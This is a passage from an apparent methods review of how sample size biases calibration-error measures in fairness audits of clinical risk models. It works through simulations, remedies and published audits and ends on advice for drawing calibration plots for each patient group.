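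| Patients assessed | Well-developed model: uncorrected ICI | Well-developed model: global inversion | Poorly developed model: uncorrected ICI | Poorly developed model: global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

If the uncorrected columns were used to compare two patient groups, the well-developed model would appear to have three times the calibration error in a group of 500 as in a group of 32,000, even though the model and the patient population are the same. The smaller group's value of 0.0130 is barely above the noise floor of 0.0120 for that sample size, and not far below the 0.0159 of a model whose true error is about four times as large. The calibration curve for a sample of 500 is so unstable because the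 sample contains only about 35 deaths.

Global inversion shrinks the false gap between the smallest and largest samples from 0.0086 to 0.0028. For the poorly developed model, it slightly overcorrects. In the group of 500, the ICI is 0.0035 too high before correction and 0.0014 too low after it. The remaining error is much smaller, but it matters in a fairness audit because it would make a small group look slightly better off than a large group with the same calibration problem.

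### Synthetic patients and the choice of bins

*KAISEN* tests an entire audit procedure on synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases. It groups the patients by 15 attributes, such as income, insurance and sex, and by three combinations of attributes. This gives 78 groups per disease, or 1,248 in all. It computes ECE for each group with ten equal-width bins and again with ten equal-mass bins.

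The equal-width and equal-mass versions of ECE ranked the 1,248 results almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The equal-width ECE averaged 0.069 and the equal-mass ECE 0.076. The two values for the same result differed by 0.010 on average and by 0.069 at most, and both versions placed the same attributes in the third with the highest errors. *KAISEN* concludes that its calibration findings do not depend on the choice of bins, and that the ECE values are uncertain by about 0.01.

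The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that equal-width and equal-mass bins gave similar rankings when there were ten of each. *KAISEN* compares the two schemes with each other but not with the true calibration error, a comparison that synthetic data make possible. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because both use the same patients and outcomes and so share most of their chance errors. Both also give higher values in smaller groups, so the two ECEs could rank the groups alike even if they contained only noise.

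Much of the total may have been noise. The median group held 308 patients, 54 of the 78 held fewer than 500, and the smallest held 30. Outcome rates ran from 17% to 38%, depending on the disease. If everyone in a group of 308 had the same risk, a perfectly calibrated model with ten equal-mass bins would have an expected ECE of 0.054 at the lowest of these rates and 0.070 at the highest. The expected ECE would be somewhat lower if risks varied within the group, and higher in the half of the groups with fewer patients. The reported averages, 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-mass bins, are not far above this range. Noise could also explain why the equal-mass average is slightly higher, since equal-mass bins spread patients over all ten bins, while equal-width bins concentrate them in a few, which reduces the effect of chance.

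Another *KAISEN* result supports the same conclusion. Recalibrating the model separately for each insurance group, by fitting a logistic curve to the group's outcomes, lowered the average ECE only from 0.064 to 0.058. Either a logistic curve couldn't correct the errors, or most of the remaining ECE was due to chance.

Varying the number of bins would have been a harder test than varying their placement. At an outcome rate of 28%, the chance ECE in a group of 308 is about 0.046 with 5 bins, 0.065 with 10 and 0.091 with 20. Those differences are several times the 0.01 uncertainty that *KAISEN* attributes to binning. Using more bins could also affect the ranking, because it adds more noise to small groups than to large ones and so pushes the order towards one based on size.

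The rankings of the 15 attributes and three combinations by maximum calibration error and by ECE had a correlation of only 0.65. But maximum calibration error, which averaged 0.341, is even more sensitive to chance than ECE. *KAISEN* counts any bin that holds at least one patient, and a bin with a single patient whose predicted risk is 50% has a gap of 0.5 whatever happens to that patient. If every bin in a group of 308 held about 31 patients, the largest of the ten gaps would average about 0.15 by chance alone. A mean of 0.341 therefore suggests real errors, nearly empty bins, or both, and the ranking by maximum error may partly reflect how many nearly empty bins each attribute produces.

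For differences in error rates, *KAISEN* accounts for sample size much better. It divides each attribute's gap by the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect, given the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group. The divided gaps had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the number of diseases in which the gap was statistically significant, compared with 0.56 for the raw gaps. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the gap was too small for the audit to detect reliably. For calibration, an auditor can use the noise floor in the same way, calculating it for each group from the standard errors alone.

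### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy for unequal group sizes is to draw a random subset of the larger group, equal in size to the smaller group, and compare the two ECEs. The bias is then similar in both, provided that the groups have similar distributions of risk. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) recommends either this method or an unbiased measure, but warns that matching a very small group can greatly reduce statistical power. A difference can therefore disappear because the sample is now too small to show it. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) notes the same risk in its own use of the method on skin lesions.

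The earlier example shows this loss. The model was off by two points for 10,000 patients and correct for 500, yet the smaller group had the higher ECE (0.034 against 0.020). If the auditor cuts the large group to 500, its ECE averages 0.038, which restores the right order. But the measured difference is then only 0.4 points, against a true difference of two points, and is about half of the chance variation in a single ECE. Matching also does not recover the size of either group's error.

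Drawing only one subset of the larger group also adds avoidable noise, because the result depends on which patients are in it. Averaging over many subsets removes most of this noise but takes more computing time. The size of the smaller group then limits the precision of the comparison, and further resampling of the larger group cannot improve it.

We now apply each remedy to groups A and B, using the three fixed bins throughout. The plug-in and inversion methods work for bins as well as curves because each bin also has a gap and a standard error.

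| Measure | Group A (1,000 patients) | Group B (200 patients) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, uncorrected | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| ECE, group A cut to 200 (average of many draws) | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| ECE, plug-in | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| ECE, local inversion | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| ECE, global inversion | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Root-mean-square error, uncorrected | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
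| Root-mean-square error, debiased | 0.017 | 0 | −0.017 |

Every remedy reduces group B's apparent disadvantage, and debiasing reverses it. The remedies give different answers about how much of the disadvantage is real because each estimates the part due to chance differently, and estimates from 200 patients are imprecise. Chance variation in group B's uncorrected ECE alone is about 0.018, at least as large as any difference in the table. If group A's matched ECE came from a single random subset instead of the average of many, it would typically differ from 0.031 by 0.013, twice the difference the auditor is trying to measure.

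For most audits, a corrected ICI reported with its noise floor seems the best of these options. It uses every patient, is in percentage points and does not depend on bins. Global inversion suits cases where the uncorrected values are close to their noise floors, which is where false disparities arise. When the values are far above their floors, the correction matters little, and the simulations suggest that it may do slight harm. The debiased root-mean-square error suits an audit that needs a squared measure, but it gives large errors extra weight, so it measures something somewhat different from ECE. Size matching is a useful check that any reader can follow.

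Confidence intervals need care with all of these measures. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest correcting the ICI in every bootstrap sample, so that the interval can include zero, and note that nobody has yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value. This approach has the same problem as the depression study. Correcting each resample removes the noise from resampling but not the noise in the original data, so the interval would tend to centre on the uncorrected ICI. For a squared error, the auditor can correct for both sources of noise by subtracting the chance term twice.

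None of the corrections makes small errors detectable in small groups. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test for miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate, again using evenly spread scores. Detecting a calibration error of two points required more than 10,000 patients, even with the bin-count search. With fewer than 500, the test was reliable only for errors above ten points. At a statin threshold of 5%, even errors smaller than ten points would matter.

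Correcting the bias in each group's estimated calibration error still leaves a bias in the comparison when there are many groups. Suppose ten groups have the same true calibration error, and each group's estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 0.008. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 0.025 by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many common measures of disparity between groups are biased in this way. They propose a corrected estimator of the variance in performance across groups, along with a measure of its uncertainty. On a real data set, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

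## What audits on patient data have found

A reader can check a published audit by calculating each group's chance ECE from its number of patients, its outcome rate and the number of bins. A gap between groups is weak evidence about the model if the reported errors are close to these values, but group size cannot explain errors many times larger.

### Skin tone and the shortage of dark-skinned patients

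Ricci Lara and colleagues trained a neural network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in 2,298 clinical photographs of 1,373 patients in Brazil. Of these images, 47% show a malignant lesion. Skin tone was recorded for only 1,494 images, and light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. The researchers split the data into training, validation and test sets in 25 different ways, trained a model on each split, and compared the two skin-tone groups across all runs.

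The model ranked lesions about equally well for light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. It tended to look worse calibrated for dark-skinned patients on ECE, maximum calibration error and adaptive calibration error, which are all computed by binning predictions. Cutting the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one removed these gaps.

At a ratio of 20 to 1, the whole collection has about 70 images of dark-skinned patients. A test set with a fifth of the images would have about 14 from dark-skinned patients and 285 from light-skinned ones. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE above 0.2 on the 14 images and about 0.06 on the 285. Reducing the larger group to 14 images raises its ECE to the same level, which would hide a true difference of several percentage points. The audit therefore shows that the original gaps weren't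 evidence of unequal calibration, but it can't show that the model is equally well calibrated for both groups.

To check that the gaps had not vanished only because of low statistical power, Ricci Lara and colleagues generated a million synthetic cases with known probabilities and left the scores undistorted, distorted them slightly or distorted them strongly. The strong distortion pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so that a true probability of 40% becomes a score of 27%. They then calculated each measure on samples of 10% to 100% of the test cases. When the scores were undistorted, all three binned measures were significantly higher in the 10% sample than in the full one. Sample size had less effect as the distortion grew, so they warn that recalibrating a model before an audit makes the audit more sensitive to group size.

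When a group is too small to match, they suggest using the calibration loss instead. They fit a logistic correction to the validation set, apply it to the test set, and record how much it lowers the Brier score or log-loss. In the synthetic data, this measure hardly changed with sample size. But they fitted one correction to all patients together, and nearly all the patients with a known skin tone had light skin. An error that affected only dark-skinned patients would barely alter that correction, so the calibration loss for those patients could be close to zero even if the model's predictions for them were badly wrong.

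A later audit had more images but still few of darker skin. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, examined the winning model from a 2020 melanoma detection contest. They used 10,982 contest images, including 261 of melanoma, and 603 images from a New York cancer centre, including 95 of melanoma. Only the New York set recorded skin type, on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. It had 22 images of type IV, including three of melanoma, and none of types V and VI, the darkest.

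One audit used a test by Feng and colleagues that searches for any set of patients whose risk the model misjudges, instead of computing a calibration error for each group. The analyst first fits several auxiliary models that predict where the true risk departs from the score, using age, sex, the site of the lesion, the hospital and the score itself. On patients held out from that step, the analyst checks whether the outcomes depart from the scores in the predicted direction. The analyst tests separately for overestimation and underestimation, and compares each result with simulated results for a perfectly calibrated model. This comparison accounts for sample size, so a small data set does not produce false alarms as it does with ECE.

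Every test rejected perfect calibration. In the contest images, the statistic was 127 for overestimation and 8 for underestimation, which suggests that the model mostly overestimated risk. Apart from the score itself, age was the characteristic most closely linked to the errors. The AUROC was similar for patients under 50 (0.942) and older patients (0.951), so it did not reveal this link. However, the researchers set the tolerance to zero, so even a trivial error would count as miscalibration in a large enough sample. The results show that errors exist and vary with age, but not how large they are in percentage points.

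Dominique and colleagues also conclude that the model was well calibrated across skin types, because skin type was not among the characteristics most closely linked to the errors. They rank each characteristic by shuffling its values and measuring how far the test statistic drops. Shuffling could hardly reveal an error confined to 22 images. They acknowledge that the lack of darker skin types may explain the result.

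### Errors too large for chance

Larger data sets can make it easier to tell real errors from noise, even within one audit. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett and colleagues) examines models that predict whether a patient will be admitted, using 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. The researchers corrected the models with multicalibration, first for race and gender separately and then for combinations such as Asian men. They repeated the process over 100 random splits of the visits into training and test halves.

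In the adult department, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) across the combined groups was 0.083 without repair, 0.074 after the separate repair and 0.065 after the combined one. In the children's hospital, it fell from 0.111 to 0.086 after the separate repair and to 0.080 after the combined one. AUROC barely changed.

Two groups in the adult department show why these averages need unpacking.

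| | Black women | American Indian or Alaska Native men |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in a test half (approximate) | 12,000 | 100 |
| ECE after separate repair | 0.102 | 0.119 |
| ECE after combined repair | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| Chance ECE with ten bins (approximate) | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The two groups have similar ECEs. For Black women, the error is about ten times what chance would produce, so the model is poorly calibrated for them both before and after the combined repair. For American Indian and Alaska Native men, however, a perfectly calibrated model would have about the same ECE as the actual one. The reported P value for their improvement is below 0.001, but it comes from 100 divisions of the same visits. It shows that the repair consistently lowers the ECE in this data set but doesn't show how the repair would perform on new patients.

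The repair was meant to bring the calibration error in every group and bin within 0.01, but the average ECE afterwards was more than six times that. Some of the remaining error is due to chance in the small groups, and some is probably there because the algorithm corrects errors in the training half that don't recur in the test half. The multicalibration criterion also can't detect errors that cancel within its bins, and neither can the audit's ECE if it uses the same bins.

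Sample size is even less of a problem in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026), which predicted survival after surgery for 418,968 men in a US cancer registry. The audit compared three training methods: a standard one, one that added a penalty for differences between racial groups in average predicted risk (on the log-hazard scale), and one that concentrated on whichever group the model fitted worst. It reported the ICI for each group, averaged over the follow-up period.

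| Group | Patients | ICI, standard | ICI, penalty | ICI, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 328,937 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 55,275 | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 18,648 | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
| Asian | 7,846 | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |
| Other | 8,262 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| Largest gap | | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.146 |
| Worst group | | 0.518 | 0.490 | 0.439 |

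The bootstrap intervals extend at most 0.013 either side of the estimates. Under standard training, the smallest groups have the lowest errors, the opposite of what sample-size bias would produce. The penalty cuts the largest gap by more than half, but mainly by making calibration worse for Hispanic, Asian and other men, which is levelling down. An auditor who looked only at the largest gap would still choose it. Worst-group training hardly narrows the gap, but it improves calibration for Black, Hispanic and other men. It raises calibration error by only 0.010 for White men, but by 0.050 for Asian men.

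However, all of these ICIs are implausibly high. The standard model's overall ICI of 0.437 means that predicted and observed survival differ by 44 percentage points on average. Its integrated Brier score was 0.287, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting a 50% chance of survival for every patient at every time point. Either the survival probabilities are badly wrong or the measures were calculated incorrectly. In both cases, differences between groups in these numbers can't be taken at face value.

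Do and colleagues' other comparison avoids this problem because it uses the model only to rank patients. Among men in the highest quarter of predicted risk under the standard model, Black men survived less often than the other groups, and Hispanic men survived more often than White men. This is only coarse evidence against sufficiency, because a quarter of all patients covers a wide range of risk, and Black men may have had higher predicted risks than others within it. Under both alternative training methods, the survival differences within risk categories were no longer statistically significant.

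### Signed errors in intensive care

In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) studied a neural network that other researchers had published as a benchmark. It uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. They tested it on patients from the Boston hospital where it was developed, then on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford, and again at Stanford after retraining it there. They assessed it with calibration-in-the-large, a signed measure that is less precise in small samples but not biased by them.

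In Boston, the model predicted an average risk of 10.4%, and 11.6% of patients died. It underestimated risk for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and overestimated it for Hispanic patients. The overall underestimate was larger at Stanford, where the model predicted an average risk of 7.0% and 10.2% of patients died. It strongly underestimated risk for Medicare patients there. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Medicare patients accounted for 3,321 stays, which kept the standard error of their death rate to about half a percentage point. But Medicare patients are older and died more often than privately insured ones, so the difference by insurance may be largely due to age.

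After retraining at Stanford, the model still underestimated risk in every group. The shortfall was smallest for Black patients, although the model was worst at ranking them by risk. Röösli and colleagues report a death rate of 7.3% among Black patients in the test set, compared with 9.3% among all Black patients in the Stanford data. When a model underestimates risk, an unusually low death rate in the test set brings the observed rate closer to the prediction. The whole Stanford data set had only 354 stays by Black patients, with about 33 deaths, and the test set included only some of them, so the apparently good calibration for Black patients may be due to chance.

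### Net benefit by group

An audit can also estimate how much the errors harm patients. Pfohl and colleagues did this for statins in 5.8 million insured Americans aged 40 to 75 with no record of cardiovascular disease or an earlier statin prescription. They compared groups by race and ethnicity, by sex, by combinations of these, and by whether patients had diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis. A quarter of the patients formed the test set.

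They measured net benefit as the reduction in heart attacks and strokes, less the harms of treatment on the same scale. Their formula simplifies to

net benefit = share treated × r × (event rate among the treated − t),

where r is the proportion of events that a statin prevents, which they put at 27.5%, and t is the treatment threshold. If doctors treat 40% of a group and 15% of those treated would have had an event, the net benefit at a threshold of 7.5% is 0.4 × 0.275 × 0.075, or about 8 events per 1,000 patients. This equals the usual net benefit multiplied by r(1 − t), so both versions rank models in the same order at a given threshold.

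Differences in net benefit between groups are easy to misread because net benefit depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In this cohort, the ten-year event rate was 25.3% in people with kidney disease and 8.3% in Asian patients. If doctors treated everyone without using a model, the net benefit would be 49 events per 1,000 in people with kidney disease and 2 per 1,000 in Asian patients. This difference comes from the event rates, not the quality of a model. Comparing models within each group is more informative, and Pfohl and colleagues mainly did this.

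Pfohl and colleagues trained one standard model on all patients and compared it with separate models for each group, models penalized for unequal AUROC or log-loss across groups, and models trained to improve the worst group's performance. The standard model usually had the highest AUROC in every group. Some alternatives were better calibrated for certain groups and gave those groups slightly more net benefit. The researchers recalculated net benefit after moving each group's threshold to the score where the true risk was 7.5% or 20%. With that adjustment, no alternative beat the standard model in any group. The extra benefit had come entirely from better calibration at the threshold, which a developer can get more simply by recalibrating.

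They found a similar pattern when they penalized unequal error rates. The standard model had modestly overestimated risk, so a light penalty improved calibration, and it reduced net benefit only slightly. Heavy penalties caused the harm described earlier. Adjusting the thresholds undid most of that harm, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as under the standard model.

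The study's assumptions are a bigger concern than its sample size. The smallest racial group, Asian patients, included around 7,700 people with known outcomes in the test set, enough that chance adds about half a percentage point to the absolute calibration error. Follow-up stopped when a patient started a statin, so the study estimates untreated risk correctly only if the weights account for why some patients started one. For patients whose race was recorded as "other", 94% of outcomes were unknown, so their estimates depend heavily on the weights. The net benefits are calculated from an assumed treatment effect, not from observed changes in health.

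Bedside scores can be checked more directly, since they take only a few values and need no bins. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) examined three of them at Stanford and counted bad outcomes among patients whom guidelines would have left untreated or sent home early. One of the three, CHA2DS2-VASc, estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of all racial and ethnic groups, it ranked patients by risk most accurately among Hispanic patients, with a C statistic (a measure like AUROC) of 0.73. Yet among patients whom a 2014 guideline would have left untreated because they scored below 2, Hispanic patients had the highest stroke rate, 3.3%. The audit traced this to patients with a score of 1, whose risk was higher than the score implied.

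Under the 2020 guideline, the stroke rate among untreated Hispanic patients fell to 1.8%. The audit concludes that the disparity vanished, but this is doubtful. The new guideline raised the treatment threshold for women to a score of 3 but left it at 2 for men, so Hispanic men with a score of 1 are still untreated and at the same risk as before. The rate fell because women with a score of 2, who had fewer strokes, joined the untreated group and lowered its average.

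The same audit found that among patients with a MELD score below 15, too low to be given priority for a liver transplant, 2.07% of women died (95% interval 0.78% to 3.64%) compared with 1.21% of men (0.45% to 2.08%). It reports a P value below 0.001 for the difference, but the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.4 percentage points. The gap of 0.86 points is therefore only about one standard error of the difference and could easily be chance. The small P value probably comes from running a t test on the 1,000 bootstrap results as if they were 1,000 patients.

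UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, and the main question was whether race should be an input. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the original version, which used race, with a later one that replaced race with the duration of fever and any earlier infection. Doctors are advised to take a urine sample by catheter when the estimated risk is 2% or more, and to start antibiotics when a second estimate, which includes the urine result, reaches 5%.

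The newer version detected infections more equally in Black children and other children. Anderson and colleagues then built a decision tree that assigned a value to each possible outcome, including an unnecessary catheter, a missed infection and an antibiotic-resistant infection. The average value per child was almost the same for the two versions (0.9504 and 0.9499, where higher is better). The newer version changed the catheter recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly from yes to no.

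They conclude that dropping race did not make outcomes significantly more equal. The gap in average value between the groups narrowed from 0.0151 to 0.0068, a change of 0.0083 with a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.0027. They report a P value of 0.44, which is hard to reconcile with those figures because a change three times its standard deviation would normally be significant. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that equal detection did not bring equal outcomes is weakly supported.

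Anderson and colleagues checked ECE and ECE parity because a decision tree gives wrong values when its probabilities are wrong, but they reported the results only in a supplementary table. With so few children, the results could not show much. About 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have a urinary infection. At that rate, even a perfectly calibrated model with ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 in 112 children and 0.05 in 180. Both values are more than twice the 2% risk at which doctors must decide.

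### Calibrated for the wrong outcome

Predicted risks can match recorded outcomes in every patient group and still mislead. The cost-based model in the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues was calibrated for cost, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model predicts whether a patient will have high costs next year. In one group, 90% of seriously ill patients receive enough care to generate high costs. In another, with worse access to care, 60% do. Assume that nobody else has high costs. Among patients with a score of 30%, 30% have high costs in each group, so the calibration error at that score is zero in both. Yet 33% of these patients in the first group are seriously ill (30/90), compared with 50% in the second (30/60). A programme that enrolled patients by score would therefore require people with poor access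 to be much sicker to qualify. Correcting for bins or group size would not reveal this, because the model is correctly calibrated for costs.

Emergency admission may have a similar problem. In the adult department that Lett and colleagues studied, staff admitted 39% of White patients, 14% of Black patients and 14% of Hispanic patients. Much of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were when they arrived. But if staff also admitted White patients more readily than equally ill Black patients, a model calibrated by group would reproduce that difference in its predictions. The researchers wanted to help hospitals reserve beds, so predicting what staff will do suited their purpose, but the same score would be a poor guide to who needs a bed.

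Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against a stand-in for the true outcome that is recorded equally well in every group. Röösli and colleagues did something similar by comparing patients' other illnesses at the same level of predicted risk. Medicare patients scored about one point higher on the Charlson index, a standard scale of the number and severity of such illnesses, than other patients with the same predicted risk. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than Obermeyer's because the model predicts death in hospital, which hospitals record well in every group, and two patients can have the same risk of dying for different reasons. An older patient may be at risk because of chronic disease and a younger one because of an injury. A difference in other illnesses at the same predicted risk is therefore a reason to look for miscalibration but doesn't prove it.

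An audit can also mislead when it groups patients by their recorded outcomes. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Overall ECE was low, about 2% for their main model, but they report severe miscalibration when cases were separated by label, especially for uncommon conditions. If "label" means the recorded diagnosis, as their description of the estimate suggests, some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk of 10%. Among patients who have the condition, the average prediction is still 10% but the observed frequency is 100%, an error of 90 percentage points. A calibration audit therefore has to group patients by something known before the outcome, such as age or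 sex.

### Which gaps survive a check for group size

The table groups the main findings by whether chance could explain them, given the number of patients. A gap that is unlikely to be due to chance may still have a harmless explanation or depend on a doubtful outcome label.

| Finding | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission model poorly calibrated for Black women (Lett and colleagues) | Yes | ECE about ten times the chance value |
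| Medicare patients' risk of death underestimated at Stanford (Röösli and colleagues) | Yes | Signed measure and 3,321 stays, though age may explain it |
| Melanoma model's errors vary with age (Dominique and colleagues) | Yes | The test allows for sample size, but the size of the errors is unknown |
| Heart risk modestly overestimated in every racial group (Pfohl and colleagues) | Yes | Thousands of known outcomes even in the smallest group |
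| Lower survival of Black men in the highest-risk quarter after prostate surgery (Do and colleagues) | Yes | Large groups, but a wide risk category |
| Skin lesion model worse calibrated for dark-skinned patients (Ricci Lara and colleagues) | No | Gap vanished when group sizes matched |
| More deaths among women than men with low MELD scores (*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators*) | No | Gap about one standard error |
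| Emergency admission model poorly calibrated for American Indian and Alaska Native men (Lett and colleagues) | Cannot tell | ECE about equal to the chance value |
| Melanoma model well calibrated across skin types (Dominique and colleagues) | Cannot tell | 22 images of type IV, none darker |
| Retrained intensive care model best calibrated for Black patients (Röösli and colleagues) | Cannot tell | Few deaths, and an unusually low death rate in the test set |
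| ECE parity of UTICalc (Anderson and colleagues) | Cannot tell | 112 and 180 children, with chance errors above the 2% threshold |
| Racial gaps in ICI after prostate surgery (Do and colleagues) | Cannot tell | Large groups, but implausibly high values |

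## Why each group needs its own calibration plot

After ruling out chance as the cause of a calibration error, an auditor still has to find out which patients get the wrong risk estimates and whether the error changes their treatment. One number per group isn't enough to determine this. Recent reviews and guidelines recommend calibration plots instead, although published fairness checks seldom assess calibration.

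### What reviews and guidelines recommend

Matos and colleagues searched five databases for papers from 2014 to 2024 and classified the fairness metrics they found as recommended under stated conditions, to be used with caution, or inadvisable. They put all five calibration metrics in the "use with caution" group. Three of these compare a summary number across patient groups (ECE, absolute calibration error or calibration-in-the-large), and the other two are the vaguely defined "equal calibration" and "well calibration". Matos and colleagues call for a calibration plot for each patient group and a measure of discrimination alongside any of these metrics. They add that the behavior of group differences in ECE or absolute calibration error has not been well studied.

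This advice is expert judgement. Matos and colleagues ran no simulations, and they ask others to test their appraisal on simulated and real patients. They may have missed work on calibration parity, because they left "parity", "bias" and "disparity" out of their search as too ambiguous. More than half of the 42 papers they included came from reference lists rather than the databases.

Van Calster and colleagues give similar advice on validating models in general. They call calibration plots with confidence intervals the key tool because a model can overestimate risk in one part of the range and underestimate it in another, and this is easy to see on a plot but not in a summary number. They recommend that every validation study report four things: the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and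 without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, keeps all four. To check fairness, they suggest separate calibration plots for subgroups, including subgroups defined by variables that the model doesn't use. For ADNEX, they draw one for each menopausal status.

Reporting guidelines are less specific. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report. Its glossary describes a plot with a smoothed curve as the best way to assess calibration, and the statement recommends evaluating performance in key subgroups. An author who combines these two points will draw a calibration plot for each group, but one who treats them separately could plot calibration for all patients together and report only the AUROC by group. Matos and colleagues say that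 TRIPOD+AI and two similar guidelines treat fairness cautiously and in little detail.

The later *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a tool for judging a study's risk of bias to cover machine learning. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis and kidney injury, used the updated tool and describes it as having 18 questions in four domains, with new criteria for algorithmic bias and for how well the data represent patients. Ben Van Calster is an author of all four documents, from the 2024 guideline to the 2026 review, so their agreement is closer to one research community's view than to four independent findings.

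Most researchers do not compare calibration across patient groups. Of the 20 studies of health-record models in *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), 12 used fairness metrics. Nine of those 12 compared error rates, and one looked at calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) counted 184 uses of performance-based metrics but only nine assessments that took calibration into account.

Two papers from late 2026 also compare patient groups using measures other than calibration. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether people will need help with daily activities. It was developed on records of US veterans, 97% of them men, and tested on 843,836 nursing home patients, 60% of them women. Calibration error rose in the new population, but the researchers compared sexes, races and age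 groups by AUC, which they acknowledge cannot establish fairness. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) follow TRIPOD+AI and assess calibration in their test patients with ECE and a plot. Their fairness check for age and sex, however, compares true and false positive rates at a threshold that maximizes the F1 score and has no clinical basis.

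### How to draw the plots

The horizontal axis is the predicted risk and the vertical axis is the observed frequency, so a curve above the diagonal means underestimation.

The analyst fits a separate smooth curve for each group by regressing the outcome on the predicted risk (or its log-odds) with local regression or splines. The method and settings should be the same for every group. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve to a plot of binned averages because patients with very different risks can share a bin. They show both for ADNEX, which is a useful check because a curve far from the binned points has either smoothed away a real calibration error or fitted noise.

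A confidence band around the curve shows how far chance could have moved it. Its width depends on how many patients have scores nearby. At a risk of 10%, 50 patients give a margin of about ±8 percentage points, and a margin of ±2 points takes about 860. The usual 95% band applies to each score separately, so the diagonal will sometimes fall outside the band at some scores even if the model is perfectly calibrated. This is more likely when the auditor plots many groups.

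Checking whether two groups' bands overlap, as readers often do, is a misleading way to compare them. If the two estimates have equal standard errors, the bands overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. An extra plot of the difference between the curves, with its own band, avoids this mistake.

A histogram of each group's predicted risks should appear beneath the curves, split by outcome if possible. Readers can then see when a large gap at a predicted risk of 60% comes from only three patients, and give it little weight. Each curve should cover only the range of predicted risks found in its group, because smoothing software may otherwise extend it further. One workable rule is to draw it between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the group's predicted risks.

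The plots for all groups need the same axes. When most patients have risks below 20%, an axis that runs to 100% squeezes the clinically important differences into one corner. The analyst can end the axis just above the risks that matter for treatment or use a log-odds scale.

Finally, the analyst draws a vertical and a horizontal line at the treatment threshold, dividing the plot into four parts. Where a group's curve runs through the upper left part, patients have a predicted risk below the threshold but a true risk above it, so doctors undertreat them. Where it runs through the lower right part, doctors overtreat them. In the other two parts, the decision is correct even if the predicted risk is wrong.

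### Two groups that no summary number separates

In earlier examples, two groups had the same ECE but errors in opposite directions, so we could tell them apart with a signed measure. Sometimes the signed measures match too. Suppose a hospital tests an ovarian cancer model in women before and after menopause, and surgeons recommend advanced surgery when the predicted risk is at least 10%. Van Calster and colleagues describe this threshold as common for ADNEX.

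| | Before menopause (1,200 women) | After menopause (300 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers at predicted 3% | 12 of 400 (3%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Cancers at predicted 8% | 56 of 400 (14%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Cancers at predicted 40% | 172 of 400 (43%) | 49 of 100 (49%) |
| ECE | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Observed minus predicted | +0.030 | +0.030 |
| O:E ratio | 1.18 | 1.18 |

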